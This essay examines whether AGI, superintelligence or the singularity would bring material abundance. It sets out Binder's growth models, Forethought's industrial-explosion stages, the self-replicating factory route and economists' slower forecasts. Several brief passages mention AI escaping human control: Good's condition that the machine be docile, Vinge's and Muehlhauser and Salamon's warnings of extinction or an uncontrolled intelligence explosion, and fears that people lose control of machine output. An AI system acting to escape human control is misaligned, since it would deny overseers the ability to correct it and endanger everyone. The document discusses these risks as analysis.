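# Material abundance: whether the technological singularity would deliver it, and the other routes to it

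## The expectation of abundance and how to measure it

Material abundance means enough physical output for every person to live as a wealthy American does today. Post-scarcity is an older name for much the same idea, though people who use it usually allow that some things would stay scarce. In the 1850s, Karl Marx thought that automation could eventually cut the labour a society needs to a minimum and free everyone's time for science and art. Since the 1960s, the hope of abundance has included a more specific mechanism, in which people build machines more capable than themselves and those machines do the remaining work.

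Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, so capability grows rapidly; this is the usual account of how AGI would become superintelligence. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve technology faster than humans can follow or control. None of these definitions includes producing goods such as steel, housing or food, so the claim that these developments would make goods plentiful needs a further argument.

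### Good, Vinge and the runaway

The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before. Good dealt only briefly with physical work, which low-grade robots would do. The main machines would design these robots and hold their "brains", in continuous communication with their bodies. He counted the robots among the problems because they would put people out of work.

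A few years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

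The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and gave the runaway its present name. He found the word "singularity" in a remark by John von Neumann, but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress getting faster. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He argued that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, they can create still greater minds in even less time, and human forecasts stop being useful.

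Vinge did not regard riches as the point of the singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also described a future in which machines never wake up, hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off, and there is no intellectual runaway. People would probably see this period as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress. One of the founding texts on the singularity therefore places the golden age in a world where the singularity fails to happen, and the idea that abundance might come without AGI is closer to Vinge's view than the usual account suggests.

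Early predictions of when superhuman intelligence would arrive have a mixed record. Good guessed 1978 in his first paper. Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed. Good's wrong date is evidence against his sense of timing, but much weaker evidence against his reasoning about machines that design machines.

### From thinking machines to cheap goods

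The inference to abundance has four steps:

1. AI does the thinking that people now do, for the same money or less.
2. The same AI operates robots, so machines do the physical work as well.
3. The robots mine, build and assemble, and part of what they make is more robots and more factories.
4. The supply of workers no longer limits production, so output multiplies and goods become cheap.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, works through the whole chain. He assumes no new technologies and no superintelligence, which makes his conclusion harder to reach. He also says that current AI systems are not close to AGI, so his argument is about what would follow if they reached it.

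Binder addresses the move from thought to physical work by arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, since jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering demand them. The hardware for physical work has existed for decades. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through similar machines. Industrial robot arms have long had more force and precision than any human arm, but they had no vision or intelligence, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost.

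This argument is persuasive about the hardware but weaker on control. Humans operate remote manipulators, and nobody yet knows how readily skill at office work would carry over to a building site. Binder can point to some early evidence from robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, having learned from recordings of people steering machines.

A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work. That takes six weeks if the robot runs day and night, which is Binder's figure, and 25 weeks if it works 40 hours a week. Neither calculation includes electricity, repairs or the computing that runs the robot, but these costs would have to be very large to make the robot a bad purchase.

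Cheap robots would still give only a one-off gain if people had to make them all. Robots that can make more robots would turn that gain into sustained growth. A firm that builds a second factory today has to find a second workforce, which investment can't manufacture. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, described a scenario in which people make the first million humanoid robots by conventional means. Those robots then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Binder calls the result an industrial explosion, meaning accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories.

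Prices should fall once this is under way, because producers would no longer pay human wages at any stage, from the mine to the shop. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to end up near the cost of the electricity that runs it. But Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

A second version of the argument relies on better technology, where Binder relies on more workers. It appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. The amount of human research grows by less than 5% a year. The computation that AI systems need to do the same work falls about tenfold each year, while the computation available to run them grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers the world could run grows about 25-fold a year. The paper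 argues that if this pace holds until AI research effort matches the human total, a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. It concedes that progress would be faster in mathematics and simulation than in fields where researchers have to wait for expensive experiments.

A world with AGI might well get both versions. The Forethought version requires an intelligence explosion, or something near it, while Binder's requires only very large numbers of AIs as capable as an ordinary competent worker. If Binder is right, material abundance doesn't require superintelligence or the singularity.

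### Who expects it now

The heads of large AI companies state the expectation most confidently. Altman predicted in 2025 that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these two and good governance people could "theoretically have anything else". The qualifier "theoretically" is important because people would also need ore, land and construction time. OpenAI's *Our principles*, from April 2026, lists "universal prosperity" as one of its principles. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that everyone can share "the abundance of the future", as CBS News reported in *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*.

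OpenAI's more recent statements add conditions. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want to accelerate the economy and share the gains widely, but they also write that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They think it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. This still allows for robots in mines and factories, though they don't specify which physical work they would hand over. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further and proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such a limit might do little to reduce material abundance, if Binder is right that AGI is enough to deliver it.

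Altman and Zuckerberg both run companies that gain when investors, customers and governments believe them. Meta's capital budget for 2026 is $145 billion, most of it for data centres. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please!, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that OpenAI's principles also serve as a rationale for some of its business moves. This self-interest makes the executives' confidence poor evidence, though it doesn't make their forecasts wrong. The case for abundance therefore has to rest on arguments that other people can check, such as Binder's and Forethought's.

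Some writers warn that a singularity could come without abundance for humans. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. Others fear that machines would produce plenty but people would lose control of it. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture whose author speaks personally, describes a market that may come to serve machines as much as people.

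### Ten times present output

Most promises of abundance are too vague to test. Forethought researchers imagine "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy", but give no quantity to aim at. Binder, by contrast, estimates that physical output would have to grow more than tenfold before everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now.

He counts physical output (tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours, houses) rather than gross domestic product, the money value of everything an economy produces, because automation would distort the prices used to calculate that value. If factories made ten times as many washing machines and sold each for a tenth of the price, people would own ten times as many, but the industry's revenue would stay the same.

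Binder gives the tenfold figure without deriving it, so it is best read as a rough estimate. It is also a minimum, because he leaves out goods that cheap production would make newly affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care, and because the target would rise if the world's population grew. The figure also doesn't show how the goods would be distributed. If a few people kept all the extra output, most people would be no better off.

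How long a tenfold rise takes depends on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines or an economy's output takes to double. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, since three multiply output by eight and four by sixteen. At 3% growth a year, output doubles roughly every 23 years and rises tenfold in about 78. At one doubling a year, a tenfold rise takes 3.3 years. The other rows below are calculated the same way, as are the times for a target twice as high.

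| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to 10 times output | Time to 20 times output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 116 years | 151 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 78 years | 101 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 47 years | 61 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 24 years | 31 years |
| 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 4.3 years |

Three per cent a year is a round number for ordinary growth that fits Binder's remark that physical output now doubles every few decades, and it serves as the baseline for judging faster routes. At that rate, without AGI or self-copying factories, the world economy would reach the tenfold mark in about 78 years, too late for most people now alive. Growth may not hold steady for that long, and at 2% it would take 116 years. The last column also shows why the roughness of Binder's figure matters more when growth is slow. If the true requirement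 is twentyfold, an economy growing at 3% needs another 23 years, while one that doubles annually needs one more year.

The bottom row is a limiting case that applies to an economy that is already fully automated and reinvests its output in growth. Binder expects that a wealthy American's living standard could reach everyone "within a decade or so" of full automation.

### Routes that do without AGI

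The AI route to abundance is to first build AGI or superintelligence, which then automates production. The factory route would use self-replicating factories run by people and specialised software. A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that together can make another such set from supplied materials. An ordinary factory that makes a thousand cars a year will still make a thousand a year a decade later. If every self-replicating factory copies itself once a year, one becomes two after a year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten, and the owners can then switch all of them to making houses or solar panels. Molecular manufacturing would apply similar growth at a far smaller scale, with machines that place atoms or molecules where a design requires. Nobody has yet built a machine of this kind that can make everyday goods.

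For these routes, the starting size matters as much as the doubling time. The 3.3 years in the table are for a whole economy that doubles every year. A single factory with a millionth of the world's output would need about 20 doublings to match today's economy and 3.3 more to reach ten times its size, which would take 23 years at one doubling a year. Starting with a thousand such factories would save ten years. The years of research before the first factory works also count. If engineers needed 40 years to perfect one, and copying it took another 23, abundance would arrive 15 years sooner than with ordinary growth of 3% a year.

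## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Machines today need people to run them, so if a country doubled its lathes and lorries but kept the same workforce, many would stand idle. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they make, by Binder's estimate, and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. In standard growth theory, a country already using the best technology can grow only as fast as it finds new ideas, because it can't manufacture workers the way it manufactures machines.

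Robots that build more robots would remove this limit. Owners could put most of their output into more mines, factories and robots, and growth would compound even without new inventions. The growth rate would then depend on how long industrial equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment.

### Measuring how fast an economy can copy itself

Economists can estimate this time from input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that aluminium smelters buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he forecast American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. US officials still survey businesses for these tables every five years. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

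John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, written g in the equation below:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment each industry needs per dollar of annual output, so gBx is the new equipment the economy must build to grow at rate g. Households and foreign buyers get nothing, because the aim is to find the maximum growth rate. For a given set of production methods, only one value of g lets all the industries grow at the same pace, and it requires one particular mix of industries.

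A made-up economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines, including robots, and the other makes materials.

- A dollar's worth of machines uses up 40 cents of materials, and a dollar's worth of materials uses up 20 cents of materials.
- To produce a dollar's worth a year, a machine maker needs one dollar of machinery and a materials producer needs two.
- A tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

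Suppose the machine makers produce $100 a year. They use $40 of materials, and the materials industry has to produce $50, since it uses $10 itself. Each industry then owns $100 of machinery, for a total of $200. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replaces worn-out ones and $80 enlarges the stock. The stock grows by 80/200, so g is 0.4 a year.

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by g, which here gives 1.7 years. This formula and all the growth rates below assume continuous compounding, so a growth rate of 0.693 a year means output doubles annually.

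If producing materials in the example took twice as much machinery, the total stock would be $300 and growth would fall to 70/300, or 0.23. If every machine ran twice as many hours, $100 of machinery would be enough and growth would rise to 0.9. If households took $40 of the $80 surplus, growth would halve to 0.2.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his article, applies the same calculation to 398 American industries. It assumes that machines do all the work but every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 production methods. In these data, private businesses own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, waterworks and public power systems, because industry couldn't run without them.

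With free labour and plants running their present hours, he gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year. The rate rises to 0.85 at "emergency" utilisation, the Census Bureau's term for wartime-style production around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and to 1.38 if every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38, because robots could service machines faster than people do, but tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool. Harder use might also wear machines out sooner, which would lower the 0.85 figure by about 0.025 and the 1.38 figure by about 0.09.

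Binder's calculation that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks depends on a price of $30,000, which is a guess about mass production, and on the robot working all 8,760 hours of the year. At $30 an hour, that is about $260,000 of work a year, more than four full-time employees would do. Binder notes that humanoid robots, which are now built in small batches with much custom engineering, cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thinks a mass-production cost below $100,000 is plausible because the parts resemble those of a car.

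The computer controlling the robot would be in a data centre. Binder uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a computer needs about a thousand trillion operations a second to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many and runs around the clock, so it could replace about 130 workers. It costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. If each worker costs $70,000 a year, the server pays for itself in 17 days. Binder's text gives about a week, but the difference hardly affects growth.

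With these costs included, growth falls only slightly. It is 0.56 a year at present hours, which doubles the economy in 1.2 years, and 0.79 a year at emergency utilisation, which doubles it in ten and a half months.

Carlsmith's estimate, however, has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so Binder also tries robots and computing at ten times the cost. Growth then drops to 0.33 a year at present hours and 0.46 at emergency utilisation. His later article says that a tenfold increase in cost would make no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of about 40%. Even so, the slower economy would double in 2.1 years.

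Robots would be a small part of what this economy makes. If production is arranged to maximise growth, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction rises from about 5% to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. An economy expanding towards this growth rate would run short of buildings, metal and machine tools long before it ran short of robots.

The result isn't peculiar to American industry. Using coarser data, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, averaging 0.54 across 16 rich countries. He leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom because flaws in the data make their rates implausibly high.

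### Ore, energy and building time

Growth on this scale would push miners into poorer deposits, where they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Iron is no obstacle, because even the worst ores contain about half as much metal as the best. For copper, nickel, lead and zinc, Binder expects mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first few doublings. This would lower the annual growth rate by only about 0.02, since mining is a small part of the economy.

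Copper becomes a more serious problem close to the tenfold output that material abundance requires. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and growing the economy tenfold would bring the total above 5,000 million, near the upper end of geologists' estimates of what exists in usable deposits. The poorest ore mined would contain about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder concedes that his smooth projection probably breaks down around this point.

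Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is practically inexhaustible. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, though, so the substitution would ease the shortage of ore but increase demand for power.

Oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and an economy five times the size of today's would need more oil than remains. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

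An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have to invest more per unit of power. At emergency utilisation and projected 2030 costs, Binder's estimate of the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. The solar figure is probably too high, because it includes only four hours of storage and nights last longer than that.

Construction time also slows growth. When an economy doubles every ten months, a company that spends two years building a factory has its money tied up for more than two doublings. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between adding materials and opening the factory is about half the building time, because builders add materials gradually. If structures had an average delay of one year and equipment had none, growth at emergency utilisation would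 fall from 0.79 to 0.60. A two-year delay would reduce it to 0.49.

### Leaving something for people

All these rates assume that nobody consumes anything. In practice people would want to consume some of the output, so Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard economic formula, to estimate how much they would set aside for growth. In this model the best growth rate is (g − ρ)/η. The discount rate ρ measures how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates put η between 1 and 2. This table gives Binder's growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. An η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.1 a year reproduce its last row.

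| Costs included so far | Present hours | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Delays of 6 months for structures, 1 month for equipment | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
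| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

The table overstates how fast a fossil-free economy could grow. Its third row doubles the equipment needed for mining and drilling, and Binder uses this to represent the cost of a renewable grid as well. At emergency utilisation, that reduces growth to 0.70, whereas his separate calculations for nuclear and solar power gave 0.50 and 0.45. If delays and consumption slowed those economies in the same proportion, they would double in three to three and a half years. A tenfold rise would then take 10 or 11 years, compared with 78 years at ordinary growth of 3%.

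Competition between countries might keep consumption low. Binder imagines two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, so a government that feared its neighbour would have a strong reason to limit consumption. That would build a large industrial base sooner but delay the houses and appliances people were hoping for.

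### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growth this fast, with plenty of shops, offices and restaurants but few factories that make machine tools. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long the first doubling would take.

Let Y be the annual output of the existing economy, and let investors put a share i of it into a new automated sector each year. That sector has capital K and reinvests everything it makes, so K grows by gK + iY a year. Starting from nothing, after t years it reaches

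K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If v is the capital needed per dollar of annual output, this happens when K = vY. Setting the two expressions for K equal and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/i)

Americans put about 13% of national output into buildings, equipment and housing. With i at 0.13, g at 0.6 and v at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors diverted only 0.1% of output, it would take 12.5 years. Binder's own results are about five and twelve years. Investing 1/130 as much delays the first doubling by only eight years, because most of the growth comes from the new sector's own reinvestment. A fairly small group of investors could therefore start an industrial explosion even if the rest of the economy carried on as usual.

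Binder also built a model with 71 industries, in which a planner chooses where to invest but may not let anyone's consumption fall. He measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs power. In the model, machinery and metals double within months, but power takes longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each unit it sells.

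| Assumptions | Energy output doubles | Energy output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Present hours, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Emergency utilisation, no construction delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Emergency utilisation, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Emergency utilisation, one-year delays, 30% of output invested | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

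The second doubling is faster than the first because by then the economy has built the industries it lacked. If the pace in the third row continued, energy output would reach ten times its present level in just under ten years. In the slowest case, this would take about 15 years. The first figure fits Binder's claim that everyone could have a wealthy American's living standard within about a decade of full automation.

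Tearing down unneeded buildings for their parts saves a few months at most, because people still use most of what exists and a surplus house is a poor source of factory equipment. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the machine-making industries can't absorb the extra investment.

These models start from the day robots and AI systems can do every job. Investors might hesitate at first, and builders would need time to learn to use robots well. But companies would probably have automated much of their work already, which would shorten the transition. The model doesn't account for oil running out, so its later doublings are less certain than its first.

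### Other production methods and cheaper power

The series then drops the assumption that industries keep their 2017 methods. A company without human employees needs no offices, canteens or payroll department, and its excavators need no cabs. Such a company would also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A building that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would outgrow the building long before it wore out.

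If robot labour were cheap, old production methods would become attractive again. Since 1947, American manufacturers have steadily replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but required more equipment per tonne of steel. As a result, the highest rate at which the economy could copy itself has fallen by more than half. A mill designed like those of 1947, with many workers, now robots, and modest equipment, would often be the better choice.

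With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The evidence for the changes varies widely. Removing what only humans need is a safe assumption, and together with short construction delays it gives a rate of 0.88 a year. The estimates of how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment are much weaker. Binder got them from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and has no measurements to support them.

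The next limit is energy. A power system has to produce as much energy as went into building it before it can contribute to a second one. The time this takes is its energy payback time, and the system's yearly growth rate can't exceed one divided by that time in years. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar power at present costs has a payback time of 1.6 years within an automated economy. This limits growth to 0.64 a year even without delays from other industries, and the economy as a whole reaches 0.48 a year.

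Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years of weather. Binder therefore sketches a system that lasts one year, with very thin panels, lightweight wiring and enough storage for the night. Even if the electricity travelled 1,000 kilometres, the system would generate the energy used to build it in 10.4 days.

The factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they are always young and have had little time to repay it. Binder accounts for this with the equation

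g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

in which g is the growth rate per day and the second term is the burden of the factories. Solving it gives a rate of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build plants stretches this to 16 days. Across his different designs the range is about ten days to a month, even with 12 days of transport at every step.

This is a ceiling for a technology that doesn't yet exist. The design depends on layered solar cells made with perovskite crystals, which nobody has deployed at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. At about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power use, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain, though seawater could supply iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Even when Binder makes energy free but leaves the rest of industry unchanged,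 the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools become the bottleneck.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches a similar doubling time with a simpler method and describes what might happen before and after growth reaches that rate. AI first directs human workers, then fully automated robot factories take over, and finally nanotechnology makes goods using very small machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial growth to begin after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly, because a company can copy a trained AI system millions of times at once, whereas building millions of robots would take years. They call the note rough and are not very confident in its methods.

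In the AI-directed stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI system watched and advised them. Forethought expects this to double the average worker's output. Better organisation would triple firms' output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would raise output about tenfold.

That would be enough for material abundance before any robot factories opened, which is a reason to doubt the estimate. The three factors overlap, since the best firms are good partly because they employ better workers. The threefold gain from organisation also looks high compared with data on American factories, where a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one.

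Equipment is another obstacle. More workers can't make ten times as many cars on the same production lines, and Binder's growth rates imply that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double output. A twofold or threefold gain seems easier to defend.

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long the stock of robots and other machines would take to double in the automated stage. One compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value the factory adds in a year. Their page lists "$2.6bn" of value produced by US manufacturing in 2022 and "$5.4bn" of physical capital, but both figures must be trillions. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis data that Binder uses, all private equipment and structures total about $27 trillion, so $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of the total and $5.4 billion a fiftieth of one per cent. The mistake doesn't affect the result,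 because the ratio of capital to annual value added is about two either way.

Those two years then fall to one year or less. The authors expect that capable AI management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. They also assume that the gains from running day and night would outweigh the cost of robot labour and the time needed to build factories.

The other estimate starts with a worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot might do six times as much, since it works three times as many hours and AI directs it as well as the best employees. It would then produce $240,000 of work a year, so a robot priced at $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

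But today's robot makers recover the cost of their factories over about ten years. If they had to recover it in one year, that part of a robot's price would be ten times as high. The paper therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are now part of the price. For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years while demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

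The agreement between Binder's estimate and Davidson and Hadshar's is weaker evidence than it seems because the two are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the comparison of equipment with output, Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series, and both estimates rely on the same American statistics. Binder's estimate deserves more weight because he follows every purchase through the supply chain and shows how the result changes when an assumption changes.

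Forethought accounts for learning, which Binder's first calculations leave out. In most industries, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production, and for the whole economy they halve after about three. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, output grows tenfold in about 3.2 years, compared with 3.3 years without learning. If costs halved at every doubling, it would take 1.8 years. Learning therefore matters less for reaching abundance than for growth afterwards.

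One way to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could eventually double is to look at how fast animal populations do. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Bacteria are faster still, but they are probably too simple to be a model for machines that rebuild an industrial economy.

The paper also projects learning curves up to the point where robots would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The middle version gives a doubling time of a few hours, but the aggressive version gives less than a second, which is physically absurd. The animals are a better guide, although they only show that fast copying is possible for living things.

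Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the energy payback time of solar panels rules out such speeds. One replied that it rules them out only for present technology, since duckweed runs on sunlight and doubles in a day or two. Binder's one-year solar design supports that reply, but engineers have yet to develop it.

### Chips, and how likely any of this is

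Chip plants may be harder to multiply than power stations, because they need specialised machines that take a long time to deliver and contain parts few companies can make. When a reader suggested that chip production would be the main bottleneck, Binder, posting as djbinder, answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic costs. He added that if chip plants took longer to build, investors could compensate by building more of them. He accepted that he might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry, and that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, though he didn't expect such costs to last.

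The hidden bottleneck is the more serious possibility. An input-output table averages all the equipment that chipmakers use, so it wouldn't show a shortage of one irreplaceable machine, such as the one that prints the smallest circuits. More investment wouldn't relieve that shortage until somebody learned to make the machine faster. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* grants that chips, robots and vehicles might limit growth more than energy does, and that their long supply chains are harder to analyse from first principles. An economy could still use older kinds of chip for much of its work, so the shortage would probably slow growth for some years without bringing it back down to 3%.

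The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum had a broader objection. They thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculations assume machines that can do all the work of production. Data on steel and electricity purchases can't show when such machines will exist, whether people will keep a few tasks, or whether governments will allow the factories. Binder writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

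## What could slow growth or leave people without its benefits

Most economists expect AI to raise the growth rate only slightly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point more than most official forecasts.

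The survey also described a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can do nearly all the work in factories and homes. Economists gave this a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even if it happened, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of only 3.5% a year. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reported that the AI specialists forecast 5.3%. Output would take 67 years to rise tenfold at the economists' rate and 45 years at the specialists' rate. In Binder's more cautious models of a fully automated economy, it would take roughly 10 to 15 years.

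So most of the gap doesn't come from different views about when capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The economists were also unsure of their own forecasts, with an 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario that ran from 1% to 7%.

The economists gave several reasons for caution. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Populations are ageing, trade wars and conflicts may slow growth, and power stations and data centres take years to build. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

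The historical argument is weak here, because no past economy could manufacture its workers. Building times matter more, but Binder's models already include delays of up to a year, and output still doubles within several years. Slow adoption is the most serious of these objections. Survey respondents were told that the rapid scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or custom might delay its use. Binder replies that such delays would postpone an industrial explosion but not slow it once it began.

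Older estimates were lower still. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and equipment combined. Binder objects that this kind of analysis assumes AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years, and the estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimated that American productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, as Fortune (2026) reported, but one good year isn't enough to establish that AI was the cause.

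### Why the slowest task sets the pace

The most developed argument for expecting slow growth is that weak links limit production. Making almost anything takes many tasks, and speeding up one helps little if the others don't keep up. For example, a builder who gets walls and roofs ten times faster still has to wait for the electrician.

Economists express this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into output. For two equally important tasks it is

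Y = (½x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½x₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of the other, just as extra wheels can't make up for a missing engine. When σ is below one, both tasks are essential, and even an infinite amount of one gives only finite output.

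If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = ½/x₁ + ½/x₂. Suppose a builder starts with one unit of each task, and prefabrication raises x₁ to 10 while the electricians still do one unit of wiring. Output rises from 1 to about 1.8. Raising x₁ to 1,000 brings output to just under 2, and output can't pass 2 unless the wiring speeds up too.

There is decent evidence that σ has been below one. Most studies of how well equipment substitutes for labour find values around 0.5. Computers provide further evidence. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%, according to a January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it.

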